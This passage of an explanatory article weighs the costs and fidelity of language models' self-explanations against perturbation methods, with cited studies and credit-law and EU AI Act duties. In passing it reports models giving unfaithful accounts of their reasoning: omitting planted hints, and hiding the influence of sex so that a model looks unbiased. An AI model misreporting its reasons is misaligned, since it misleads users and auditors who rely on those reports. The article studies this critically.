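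A failed check is harder to interpret. In the earlier two-sentence review, deleting "The acting is poor" leaves the label negative, because "The plot is dull" is enough by itself. An explanation that cites the acting would fail a check that requires the label to change, even though the acting sentence contributed more to the label than the plot sentence. The more repeated complaints a review contains, the more often good explanations will fail this way.

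A second call can separate redundant evidence from irrelevant text. It keeps only the cited sentences, so it costs just 145 units. The two calls have four possible outcomes:

| | Cited sentences alone give the same label | Cited sentences alone give a different label |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting them changes the label | They were necessary and sufficient | They were necessary, but only together with other text |
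| Deleting them changes nothing | The rest of the review also supports the label | Nothing suggests that they mattered |

Only the last outcome counts strongly against the explanation. A user who makes just the first call can't tell it apart from redundancy.

Besides redundancy, the label might stay the same in both calls because the model gives that label to almost anything. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested explanations from three small open models by masking more and more of each text. The models sorted 200 food recall notices by type of hazard and 200 film-review snippets by sentiment. With every word masked, Gemma 2B still labelled all the notices "biological" and all the snippets "negative". For a model like that, almost any cited sentence will seem sufficient for a negative label, and deleting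 the sentence will seldom change the label.

A user can find the model's default label by making one call per prompt with an empty review. The result may not apply to other tasks. Llama 3 8B's replies mentioned the missing text for 83 per cent of the fully masked recall notices, but for only 19 per cent of the film snippets.

### Testing a proposed edit

With a counterfactual explanation, the user knows in advance what the test should show. In one of the 2024 examples, Llama 3 8B gave a negative label to a snippet that ended "Alas, these are only hints." The researchers asked the model to flip the label by changing as few words as possible, and it rewrote the ending as "And indeed, these are more than just hints." One more call to the model shows whether the new version flips the label.

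Redundant evidence doesn't cause false failures here. If other complaints keep the label negative after the edit, the edit was not enough, and the check correctly rejects it.

The edits worked much more often on some tasks than on others. The table shows the validity that Randl and colleagues measured in 2024. It also shows a separate estimate of how many tries a user would need for a 95 per cent chance of at least one valid edit, assuming every try had the same independent chance of success.

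| | Food recalls, valid | Tries needed | Film reviews, valid | Tries needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11% | 26 | 39% | 7 |
| Gemma 7B | 41% | 6 | 95% | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 9 | 94% | 2 |

*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that repeatedly samples candidate edits and checks whether each one flips the label. It samples at a high temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. The paper also introduces a formula for estimating the number of tries. On three classification tasks, with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP.

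The arithmetic for independent tries is simple. If a share p of candidates is valid, the chance of getting at least one valid edit in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.4, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.6^5 = 92 per cent in five tries and 1 − 0.6^6 = 95 per cent in six. A user who stops at the first success, or after six failures, makes 2.4 tries on average.

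But 40 per cent is an average over many texts, and the chance of success may differ greatly between them. Suppose each try succeeds 80 per cent of the time for half the texts and never for the other half. The average is still 40 per cent, but six tries produce a valid edit for only about 50 per cent of texts.

The failures on the food recalls suggest this is a practical problem. Llama tended to replace one hazard with another of the same kind, such as "salmonella" with "e. coli", which leaves the label at "biological". The Gemma models often put asterisks around the important word instead of replacing it. Repeating the request won't help if the model keeps making the same mistake. Sampling at a high temperature helps because the candidates differ more. Randl and colleagues also suggested naming the target label in the prompt, which should prevent swaps between hazards of the same kind.

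The number of units a try takes depends mostly on how much text the model has to write. Rewriting the whole 400-token review takes 2,000 units for the writing, 500 for reading the original prompt and 505 for testing the result, or about 3,000 in all. At an average of 2.4 tries, the total is about 7,200 units, compared with 9,700 for occlusion. All six tries would take 18,000, nearly twice as much as occlusion. If the model writes only the replacement for one sentence and a program inserts it, a try takes about 1,130 units, and the average total falls to 2,700.

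Even six complete rewrites would take about 1/35 as much computation as Kernel SHAP with the package's default settings. SHAP scores every sentence, while a valid counterfactual reveals one change that is enough to flip the label. Someone who wants to know what would have led to a different decision may prefer the counterfactual regardless of how much computation it takes, but finding all the influences on a label would require many counterfactuals.

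Trying several edits also increases the risk of a false pass, because a language model may not always give the same label to the same text. If a useless edit has a 3 per cent chance of flipping the label by accident, six useless edits have a 17 per cent chance of producing at least one false pass. Testing the edit that passed once more, which uses another 505 units, removes most of this risk.

The model's first answer reflects how well it can predict its own behaviour, but an edit chosen because it passed testing on the sixth try shows only that the model can propose plausible edits. That edit is still a true description of how the model treats the text, which is all most users need.

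### Valid edits that explain little

A validity check doesn't show whether an edit was larger than necessary. To measure this, Mayne and colleagues designed their 2025 study of counterfactuals around prediction tasks small enough that they could list every possible input. One task was to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected each model's prediction for all 1,920 possible combinations, so for any input they knew the nearest one that would change the prediction. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

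When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always produced a valid one. OpenAI's o3 always did, but its edits overshot the nearest successful edit by 16 per cent of the dataset's full span on income, 42 per cent on house prices and 50 per cent on heart disease. When o3 had to change a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46 per cent of cases, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. The largest possible house would be expensive, but knowing that doesn't help anyone understand why the model gave the original house a lower price.

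Asking for the smallest possible edit caused the opposite problem. On the income task, average validity fell from 97 to 36 per cent because most edits were too small to change the prediction. The valid edits were very close to the minimum (o3 overshot by only 1 or 2 per cent). No model found an exact minimal edit in more than 32 per cent of cases on any task.

Most of these failures were systematic. Mayne and colleagues tried 50 wordings of the income prompt on Llama 3.3 70B, and 91 per cent of the invalid edits stayed invalid under all of them. The model's predictions did vary with the wording in a narrow region around the point where the prediction changes. The smallest valid edits fall in that region, so they most need a second test.

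The two findings can be combined by asking for minimal edits and sampling until one works, but repeated tries would probably help less than a simple calculation suggests. At 36 per cent validity, seven independent tries would give a 96 per cent chance of success. However, the small edits succeeded mainly when the original input was already close to the point where the prediction changes. For inputs further away, a model that makes equally small edits every time will keep failing.

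A more reliable approach is to start with a valid edit that is too large and shrink it. In the earlier heart disease example, suppose the model had proposed lowering the patient's blood pressure from 135 to 71. Even if that edit is valid, it is useless as an explanation because a pressure that low would be an emergency. The tester can try the midpoint, 103, and then keep halving the interval in which the prediction changes. Six calls narrow the 64-point gap to one point, assuming the prediction changes only once between the two values.

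For text, the tester can undo the edit piece by piece. If a proposed version of the review changes five sentences, restoring them one at a time takes five calls, or about 2,500 units. The tester keeps each restoration that leaves the new label in place. This can remove unnecessary changes, but it can't find a smaller edit that changes different sentences.

Later results on text look better, partly because the measure is more lenient. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The models' edits mostly stayed close to the original text. But nobody can list every possible film review, so the study could not compare an edit with the smallest one that would have changed the model's answer. A long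 review with ten changed words scores as very close to the original even if changing one word would have been enough.

In this study, each doubling in model size went with a rise of 12 percentage points in how often the edit flipped the model's own label. Larger models also made more of their changes in passages that people had marked as evidence. Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its counterfactuals. The difference may come from the choice of models. The smallest model Mayne and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, while Kalyvas and colleagues started at 1 billion, where many models struggle to edit a text successfully. The trend can't continue for long, since the six doublings from 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters already correspond to a rise of 72 percentage points out of a possible 100.

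Kalyvas and colleagues also compared three ways of asking for the edit. One prompt made the model first identify the key evidence for its label and then change that evidence. These edits were smaller and overlapped more with the passages people had marked, but they tended to flip the label less often. Keeping the prediction and the request for an edit in the same conversation worked best in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. A user who chose a prompt by reading the edits would therefore probably pick the wrong one. The user could instead run a hundred edits from each prompt through the model and compare how often the label flips. The tests alone would cost about $1.20 at the prices used here.

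### Using self-explanations to choose what to test

Checking starts with a finished explanation and accepts or rejects it. Ellmer, the hybrid method that Teofili and colleagues built after comparing self-explanations with post-hoc methods, uses self-explanations only to choose where perturbation should look. It works like this:

1. Ask the model for three self-explanations, using the plain prompt, the one with step-by-step reasoning and the one with ten worked examples.
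2. Take the k highest-scoring features from each. For whole fields of a record, k is half the number of fields. For single words, it is 5.
3. Count how often each feature appears in the three lists, and keep the k that appear most often.
4. Add up the attribution scores of the features kept. If the total is not above 0.5, increase k until it is, or until every feature is included.
5. Run a post-hoc method such as Certa, Lemon or Minun, but let it change only these features.

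The method does not use the scores from the self-explanations after the fourth step. The final explanation comes from perturbation, so a poor ranking in the self-explanations does no harm as long as the lists include the important features.

Explanations from the Certa version of Ellmer were almost as faithful as those from Certa itself, with an average difference of 0.01 in the area under the removal curve. Both methods produced valid counterfactuals every time. This is more impressive for Ellmer, because Certa can copy every field if necessary, which guarantees a perfect score. Ellmer can normally use only some of the fields, so the fields that the model named must have been enough to change its answer.

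Across all versions and datasets, the full post-hoc methods kept a small but statistically significant advantage. Ellmer's explanations were about equally good for right and wrong answers, unlike Claude's self-explanations.

The size of the saving is less clear. The factor of ten to a hundred given earlier comes from the study's results section, but in the abstract Teofili and colleagues put the saving at up to one order of magnitude, which makes ten the maximum instead of the minimum. Anyone planning a budget should assume a factor of ten at most and measure the saving on their own data.

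The saving depends on which method Ellmer restricts. In the film review, suppose three self-explanations of 60 tokens each narrow the 20 sentences down to five. The first explanation comes with the label and adds 300 units, and two more calls use about 800 each, which brings the subtotal to 1,910. (Ellmer's own prompts would use more, because they include reasoning and worked examples.) Occlusion on the five sentences adds 2,425 units. The total is 4,335, a little under half of what occlusion on all 20 sentences would need.

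Exact Shapley values benefit far more, because each sentence excluded from testing halves the number of combinations. Five sentences have 32 combinations, and the original prediction covers one of them. The other 31 calls cost about 14,000 units, which brings the total to 16,000, or 13 cents. Kernel SHAP on all 20 sentences costs $5.09 and gives only estimates.

However, the 32 combinations don't give the same scores as a full calculation, because the other 15 sentences stay in every copy. If one of those 15 repeats a complaint from a named sentence, the named sentence will get a low score. If both sentences are among the five, some combinations leave out both, which can reveal the overlap.

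It is also uncertain how much of Ellmer's success comes from the self-explanations. When Ellmer works with whole fields, it keeps at least half of them, and records in most of the datasets have only three to eight fields, so a random half would often include the field that mattered. Teofili and colleagues do not report a version with randomly chosen fields, which would show how much the model's suggestions add. Without that comparison, the results for single words are better evidence, because five words are a small part of a typical record.

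### Finding influences that no self-explanation names

A feature missing from all three lists may never reach the perturbation step. The safeguard in the fourth step offers little protection against this because it relies on the model's own scores. If the model gives high scores to the wrong features, the total passes 0.5 at once and the search stays narrow.

Asking three times is of limited help. Suppose each self-explanation independently has a 25 per cent chance of naming such an influence, about the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned planted hints. At least one of the three will name it 58 per cent of the time, but at least two will do so only 16 per cent of the time. Ellmer favours features that appear in several lists, so one that appears only once can be dropped. Keeping every feature from all three lists would be safer, but could mean testing up to three times as many.

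The omissions are unlikely to be random. The models in Brandl and Eberle's study, for example, tended to leave out details such as news agencies' names. Those details are often irrelevant, but if a classifier has learned that one agency's articles usually get a certain label, its self-explanations may never include the agency's name, however many times someone asks.

A few tests on unnamed features could expose such gaps. In the running example, 15 of the 20 sentences are unnamed. Deleting three of them one at a time costs 1,455 units, or 1.2 cents. If exactly one of the 15 has a large effect, these three tests have only a 20 per cent chance of finding it.

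Deleting sentences in groups covers more of the review for less money. The tester divides the 15 sentences at random into three groups of five and deletes one group per call. The three calls cost 1,215 units, and each unnamed sentence is deleted in one of them. If the confidence drops in one call, the tester can find the sentence responsible by deleting that group's sentences one at a time, which takes five more calls and costs another 2,425 units. The tester can still miss two sentences whose effects cancel out, or a complaint that appears in two groups.

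A service that explains many reviews can test a random sample, rather than every review, to estimate how often the self-explanations leave something out. Deleting one randomly chosen unnamed sentence from each of 300 reviews costs $1.16. If no deletion noticeably lowers the model's confidence, the service can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of unnamed sentences matter, since 0.99^300 is just under 0.05.

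That is weaker than it sounds, because each review has 15 unnamed sentences. If nearly 1 per cent of those sentences mattered and no review had more than one, nearly 15 per cent of reviews would still have an incomplete explanation. Testing all 15 sentences in groups costs $2.92 for the same 300 reviews and gives an upper limit of 1 per cent on the share of reviews with incomplete explanations, though grouping can hide some effects. The price is the same whether the service handles 10,000 or 10 million reviews a month, but the test has to be repeated when the model or the kind of review changes.

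The tests should also cover text outside the review, such as the instructions or a line with the reviewer's name, because a hint could be planted there. Dividing the 100 tokens of instructions into five parts and deleting each in turn adds 2,425 units per review, or $5.82 for the sample. Deleting an instruction can change the label for legitimate reasons, so someone has to read the parts that affect the label and decide whether they should.

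## When the cheap explanation is worth its risk

Checking a self-explanation adds a cent or two per review and still misses some false explanations. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much someone would lose by believing a false explanation and how many people read the explanations.

### A simple decision rule

As an illustration, suppose a user has to choose between a self-explanation and a perturbation method. The self-explanation is the better choice if

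money saved > extra chance of being misled × loss if misled

The extra chance of being misled is the difference between the two error rates, because perturbation scores can mislead people too. If the self-explanation saves $0.10 but misleads people 20 percentage points more often, it breaks even when each mistake costs $0.10 / 0.20 = $0.50. That is one minute of work at $30 an hour, so even small mistakes can cancel the saving.

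In the running example, a self-explanation saves 7.5 cents compared with occlusion and $2.44 compared with 1,000 LIME calls. With the same 20 points of extra error, the break-even loss is 38 cents compared with occlusion and $12.19 compared with LIME.

The extra chance of being misled is the hardest number to find. The area under a removal curve doesn't give the probability that someone will believe something false. The rate of invalid counterfactuals is the closest measure, since each one is a false statement that a person might act on. In the database study by Teofili and colleagues, the smallest gap in how often a model's own edits and a post-hoc method's edits worked was about 6 percentage points, for Claude against Minun. The best self-generated edits worked in 81 per cent of cases, 19 points below Certa's. If the saving were $2.44, those gaps would put the break-even loss at about $41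 and $13. The figures will differ for other tasks, so a user would do better to test a hundred explanations from their own system.

### Explanations that nobody reads

A self-explanation in the same call as the label adds to the cost of every prediction, while perturbation can wait until someone asks. Perturbation on request is cheaper overall if

share of predictions questioned < cost of one self-explanation / cost of one perturbation explanation

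For LIME, the limit is 300 / 305,000, or about 1 prediction in 1,000. For occlusion, it is 300 / 9,700, or about 1 in 32. People who ask for reasons can often wait a day, so occlusion can run as a batch job at half price, which raises its limit to about 1 in 16.

The user can also ask the model for its reasons afterwards, in a separate call that uses about 820 units. Asking afterwards uses fewer units in total than explaining every label, unless people question more than about two in five labels. The table shows the total units used by explanations for 100,000 reviews.

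| Reviews questioned | Self-explanation with every label | Asking the model afterwards | Occlusion on request | LIME on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $240 | $0.66 | $7.76 | $244 |
| 1,000 | $240 | $6.56 | $78 | $2,440 |
| 10,000 | $240 | $66 | $776 | $24,400 |

If people question 1 per cent of the labels, running occlusion on just those labels costs a third as much as generating self-explanations for all of them, and most of the self-explanations would go unread. The service therefore doesn't have to give up fidelity to save money.

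Asking a model to explain its answer in a later prompt probably doesn't make the explanation less faithful than asking in the same prompt. Sarkar's objection to self-explanations applies equally to both. But reasoning written before the answer helped readers predict a model's behaviour far more than an explanation written afterwards did. A service that uses this reasoning has to save it when the model makes the prediction. It also has to keep the input and access to the same version of the model, or any later explanation will describe a different model.

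People are more likely to question labels that look wrong, so the explanations they read are more likely to mislead them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of labels are wrong, and that self-explanations mislead readers about 10 per cent of the right labels and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 12 per cent of all explanations mislead. But if people read explanations only for the labels they question, and half of those labels are wrong, 30 per cent of the explanations they read mislead. Of the three models that Teofili and colleagues tested, only Claude was markedly worse at explaining wrong labels than right ones.

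### How explanations affect people's trust

False explanations would do little harm to a reader who could spot them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers. They recruited high-school graduates online and showed each one eight difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but mostly not enough to solve the problems, and they earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

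Five groups of 25 people saw the model's answers. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation arguing for the answer, and an explanation giving arguments for and against it. The table shows the results in per cent. False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What participants saw | Answers accepted | False trust | Judgements that were right |
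|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3 | 47.3 | 53.8 |
| Explanation for the answer | 66.0 | 43.9 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3 | 40.9 | 60.4 |
| Full reasoning | 64.5 | 41.9 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 58.5 | 43.6 | 56.2 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures are somewhat more favourable. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 60.9 to 75.0 per cent, while acceptance of wrong answers rose by only about 5 points, judging by the other figures. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. But with about 200 judgements per group, a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

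The study is a good test of whether an explanation can be convincing without reflecting how a model reached its answer, because another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for R1's answers. Those arguments could not draw on R1's process, but they still made people more willing to accept its answers. The two-sided version did not raise acceptance and had the lowest false trust.

Earlier studies that Palod and colleagues review had similar findings. Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw only one kind of explanation rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with older AI systems, whether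 or not the systems were right. Switching to perturbation scores may therefore make the explanation more accurate without making its readers more careful.

*LLM4Trust* (2026), a study of how well language models estimate how far one party can trust another, had a more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions with and without the model's explanations, which raised their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. But if the model was usually right on those questions, explanations that merely persuaded people would have had the same effect. Palod and colleagues avoided this problem by making half of the answers wrong.

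### What a wrong explanation costs in different uses

The table applies the decision rule to five uses, with invented losses. The last two columns show how much extra error a user could accept before the perturbation method becomes the better choice.

| Use | Loss if misled | Extra error accepted, against occlusion | Extra error accepted, against LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding passages to verify | $0.50 | 15 points | any |
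| Sorting cases for review | $1 | 7.5 points | any |
| Debugging a model | $400 | 0.02 points | 0.6 points |
| Checking 1,000 records for bias | $100,000 | 0.08 points | 2.4 points |
| Giving a person reasons for a refusal | $500 | 0.02 points | 0.5 points |

When a user only wants to know where to look, an explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful. Suppose a support worker is told that a review was labeled "negative" because of sentences 4 and 11. The worker can read both in a few seconds, and if they are complaints, they support the label whether or not the model relied on them. Sarkar gives the example of an AI system that writes spreadsheet formulas, whose users need to know what a formula does much more than how the model produced it. Mistakes in these cases mostly waste a little time, and each user can catch them separately.

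This holds only if the user really verifies the answer. Sarkar describes New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check them by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real and available in legal databases. A user who verifies answers this way risks the full consequences of a wrong decision instead of a minute's work.

Sorting is similar when the explanation describes the input. A cinema chain might group 100,000 reviews by main complaint so that staff can read the ones about poor sound first. Fidelity hardly matters, because a complaint about the sound is a fact about the review. Random mistakes also partly cancel out in the totals, since each group gains some reviews by mistake and loses others.

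But if the staff use the explanations to find wrong labels, an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't reflect how the model chose the label is useless at best. A convincing explanation makes a wrong label look right, so the errors that get through are biased in one direction, and staff never see the mistakes with the most convincing explanations. The chain can estimate how many mistakes it is missing by having staff read a random sample of the reviews that weren't selected for checking.

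A developer debugging a model needs to know what caused a particular mistake, so an unfaithful explanation is harmful. If it attributes the mistake to a joke that had no effect on the label, the developer may spend a day collecting examples of jokes. Looking at many failures together filters out random errors in the explanations, but doesn't reveal an influence they always omit. Teofili and colleagues suggest that hard cases may cause both wrong answers and less coherent explanations, which would make self-explanations least reliable in the cases developers study. Their evidence is mixed, though. With the plain prompt, Claude's proposed edits worked about 12 points more often after wrong answers than after right ones, while with the other two prompts they worked 11 to 13 points less often.

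Cost is rarely a reason to skip testing during debugging. For 50 misclassified reviews, occlusion costs $3.88 and LIME $122, both less than a few hours of a developer's time. Self-explanations are still a good source of ideas about what to test first, since each idea takes only one call to try.

### Comparing groups for bias

Averaging over many cases reduces random errors but not errors that always go the same way. If each explanation's score has a random error of typical size s and a constant error b, the expected squared error of an average over n cases is

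b² + s²/n

Suppose the random part of the error, s, is 0.30 and the constant part, b, is 0.05. Averaging over 36 people reduces the random part to 0.05, and averaging over 900 reduces it to 0.01, but the constant part stays at 0.05. The constant part cancels out when an auditor subtracts one group's average from another's, provided it is the same in both groups, which the auditor has to test.

Errors in self-generated counterfactuals tend to repeat. Mayne and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.3 70B to edit people's records so that its prediction would change to an income above $50,000. The model often chose an age between 30 and 50 and a bachelor's degree. An auditor who counted such edits over thousands of records might only be measuring the model's tendency to propose them. A larger sample would then make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

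Omissions are more dangerous, because an explanation that never mentions sex will make the model look unbiased, as GPT-5.2's did in the car dilemma. The income predictions in the same study didn't show this pattern, but an audit is meant to find out whether this particular model is biased, so a plausible explanation that misrepresents how the model made its prediction is harmful here.

The auditor can test directly for the effect of stated sex by changing it in each record, running the model again and counting the labels that change. With records as long as the running example, 1,000 extra calls cost about $4, compared with $2.40 for 1,000 self-explanations. Running the unchanged records a second time costs another $4 and shows how many labels change by chance. If no label changes when the stated sex does, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the change would alter fewer than 0.3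 per cent of labels on similar records. The test doesn't cover indirect signals such as first names, so the auditor has to vary those as well.

### Reasons for a decision about a person

An applicant who is refused a loan gets one explanation, so errors can't average out for that person. If the explanation wrongly gives low income as the reason, the applicant may spend months trying to earn more and then be refused again. Self-generated counterfactuals could regularly lead to this, because models that try to find the smallest sufficient change usually propose one that is too small.

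The decision rule is also incomplete here because the lender saves the money while the applicant suffers the loss. A lender that counts only its own costs will choose the cheap explanation too often. Legal duties to give reasons can correct this, but they differ in how clearly they require those reasons to reflect how the model made its prediction.

US credit law explicitly requires lenders to explain refusals accurately. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules on notifying applicants, lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a credit score may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name the factor, for example "age of automobile", even if the connection with credit risk is unclear to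 the applicant. It need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, and the Bureau advises that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

The CFPB describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons, though the law doesn't require a particular method. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who barely passed. The other uses the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for payment history, 15 for income and 30 for length of residence, and people who barely passed average 40, 25 and 32. The applicant falls short by 35, 10 and 2 points, so payment history and income are the main reasons. For a score that adds up points, occlusion gives the same shortfalls if the tester replaces each factor's points with the average.

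A language model doesn't award separate points, so a lender using one has to find the shortfalls another way. It could replace one field at a time with a typical value from successful applications and run the model again. This would cost about 8 cents for a 20-field record the length of the running example. The CFPB also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results. A self-explanation might give such results in a particular case, but the lender can't know that without testing. High average accuracy wouldn't be enough either, because each applicant is entitled to accurate reasons.

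If a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person reviewed. When an automated score neither approves nor rejects an application and an employee then refuses it, the reasons have to come from both steps. A lender therefore can't replace the employee's reasons with a model's explanation.

Notice deadlines give lenders time to run perturbation tests on request. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a lender has 30 days to send an adverse action notice, which must either give the specific reasons or tell applicants that they have the right to request them. A lender that chooses the second option needs to run tests only for applicants who ask, and has time to use the lower batch price.

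The EU's AI Act is less explicit. Its current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those used in employment, education and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must provide the explanation.

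Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to match what drove the model's output, but it may do so in effect, since a false account of the main elements of a decision is hard to call meaningful. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that gives the wrong reason does not do this, because the person will dispute something that did not affect the result.

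Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act began to apply in general, because the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not postpone it. The Omnibus did postpone the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that these include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Article 86 depends on that classification, so until December 2027 a company could plausibly argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk.

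Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contains an equivalent right. For companies that operate in both the EU and the US, the US credit rules are the safer guide to how accurate an explanation should be.

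### Should people act on explanations that may be unfaithful?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that researchers should also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make informed decisions and take useful action. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially highly actionable. They also doubt that perturbation tests can properly measure how faithful self-explanations are, because a language model's answer can change between identical runs or when a comma is removed.

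Herrewijnen and colleagues are more cautious than their title suggests. They call actionability a complement to fidelity, not a substitute, and state that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. To reconcile this with their doubts about fidelity, they propose treating self-explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, who can compare those arguments with the patient's records without knowing how the model produced them.

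Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest using language models to put the results of more faithful methods into plain language, with checks for invented claims. Hong and Roth found that rewriting perturbation results as fluent prose removed most of their value to readers, which is a reason for caution about this approach. Herrewijnen and colleagues offer no experiment that measures actionability. They also set aside simulatability, although it measures something close to actionability, since a reader who can predict what a model will do next is better able to act.

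Sarkar is more critical, arguing that presenting self-explanations as real explanations is a dark pattern, a design that misleads users, and that it can weaken people's judgement. Mayne and colleagues likewise warn that unreliable counterfactuals could lead to wrong decisions in high-stakes settings. On this view, a convincing but wrong explanation is worse than none, because people with no explanation know they still have to find out why.

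Much of the disagreement comes down to how often explanations are wrong and what is at stake. If p is the chance that a self-explanation is wrong and its reader believes it, the explanation is better than none when

(1 − p) × gain from a right explanation > p × loss from a wrong one

Suppose a right explanation saves the support worker 30 cents' worth of time and a wrong one loses 50 cents. The explanation is worth having if p is below 37.5 per cent. If a right explanation is worth $100 to a patient and a wrong one costs $10,000, p has to be below 1 per cent. None of the fidelity results described earlier comes close to showing that self-explanations are that reliable.

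Sarkar would still allow the text, but he proposes that a model asked for its reasons should reply that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against its answer. This is close to what Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend for doctors, and it resembles the two-sided explanation that produced the least false trust in Palod and colleagues' study. In the running example, doubling the explanation to 120 tokens would raise its cost from 0.24 to 0.48 cents, about a sixteenth of the cost of occlusion. Such arguments could help a loan officer review a decision, but a lender could not send them to a refused applicant as the reasons for the refusal, because they don't describe what the model relied on.
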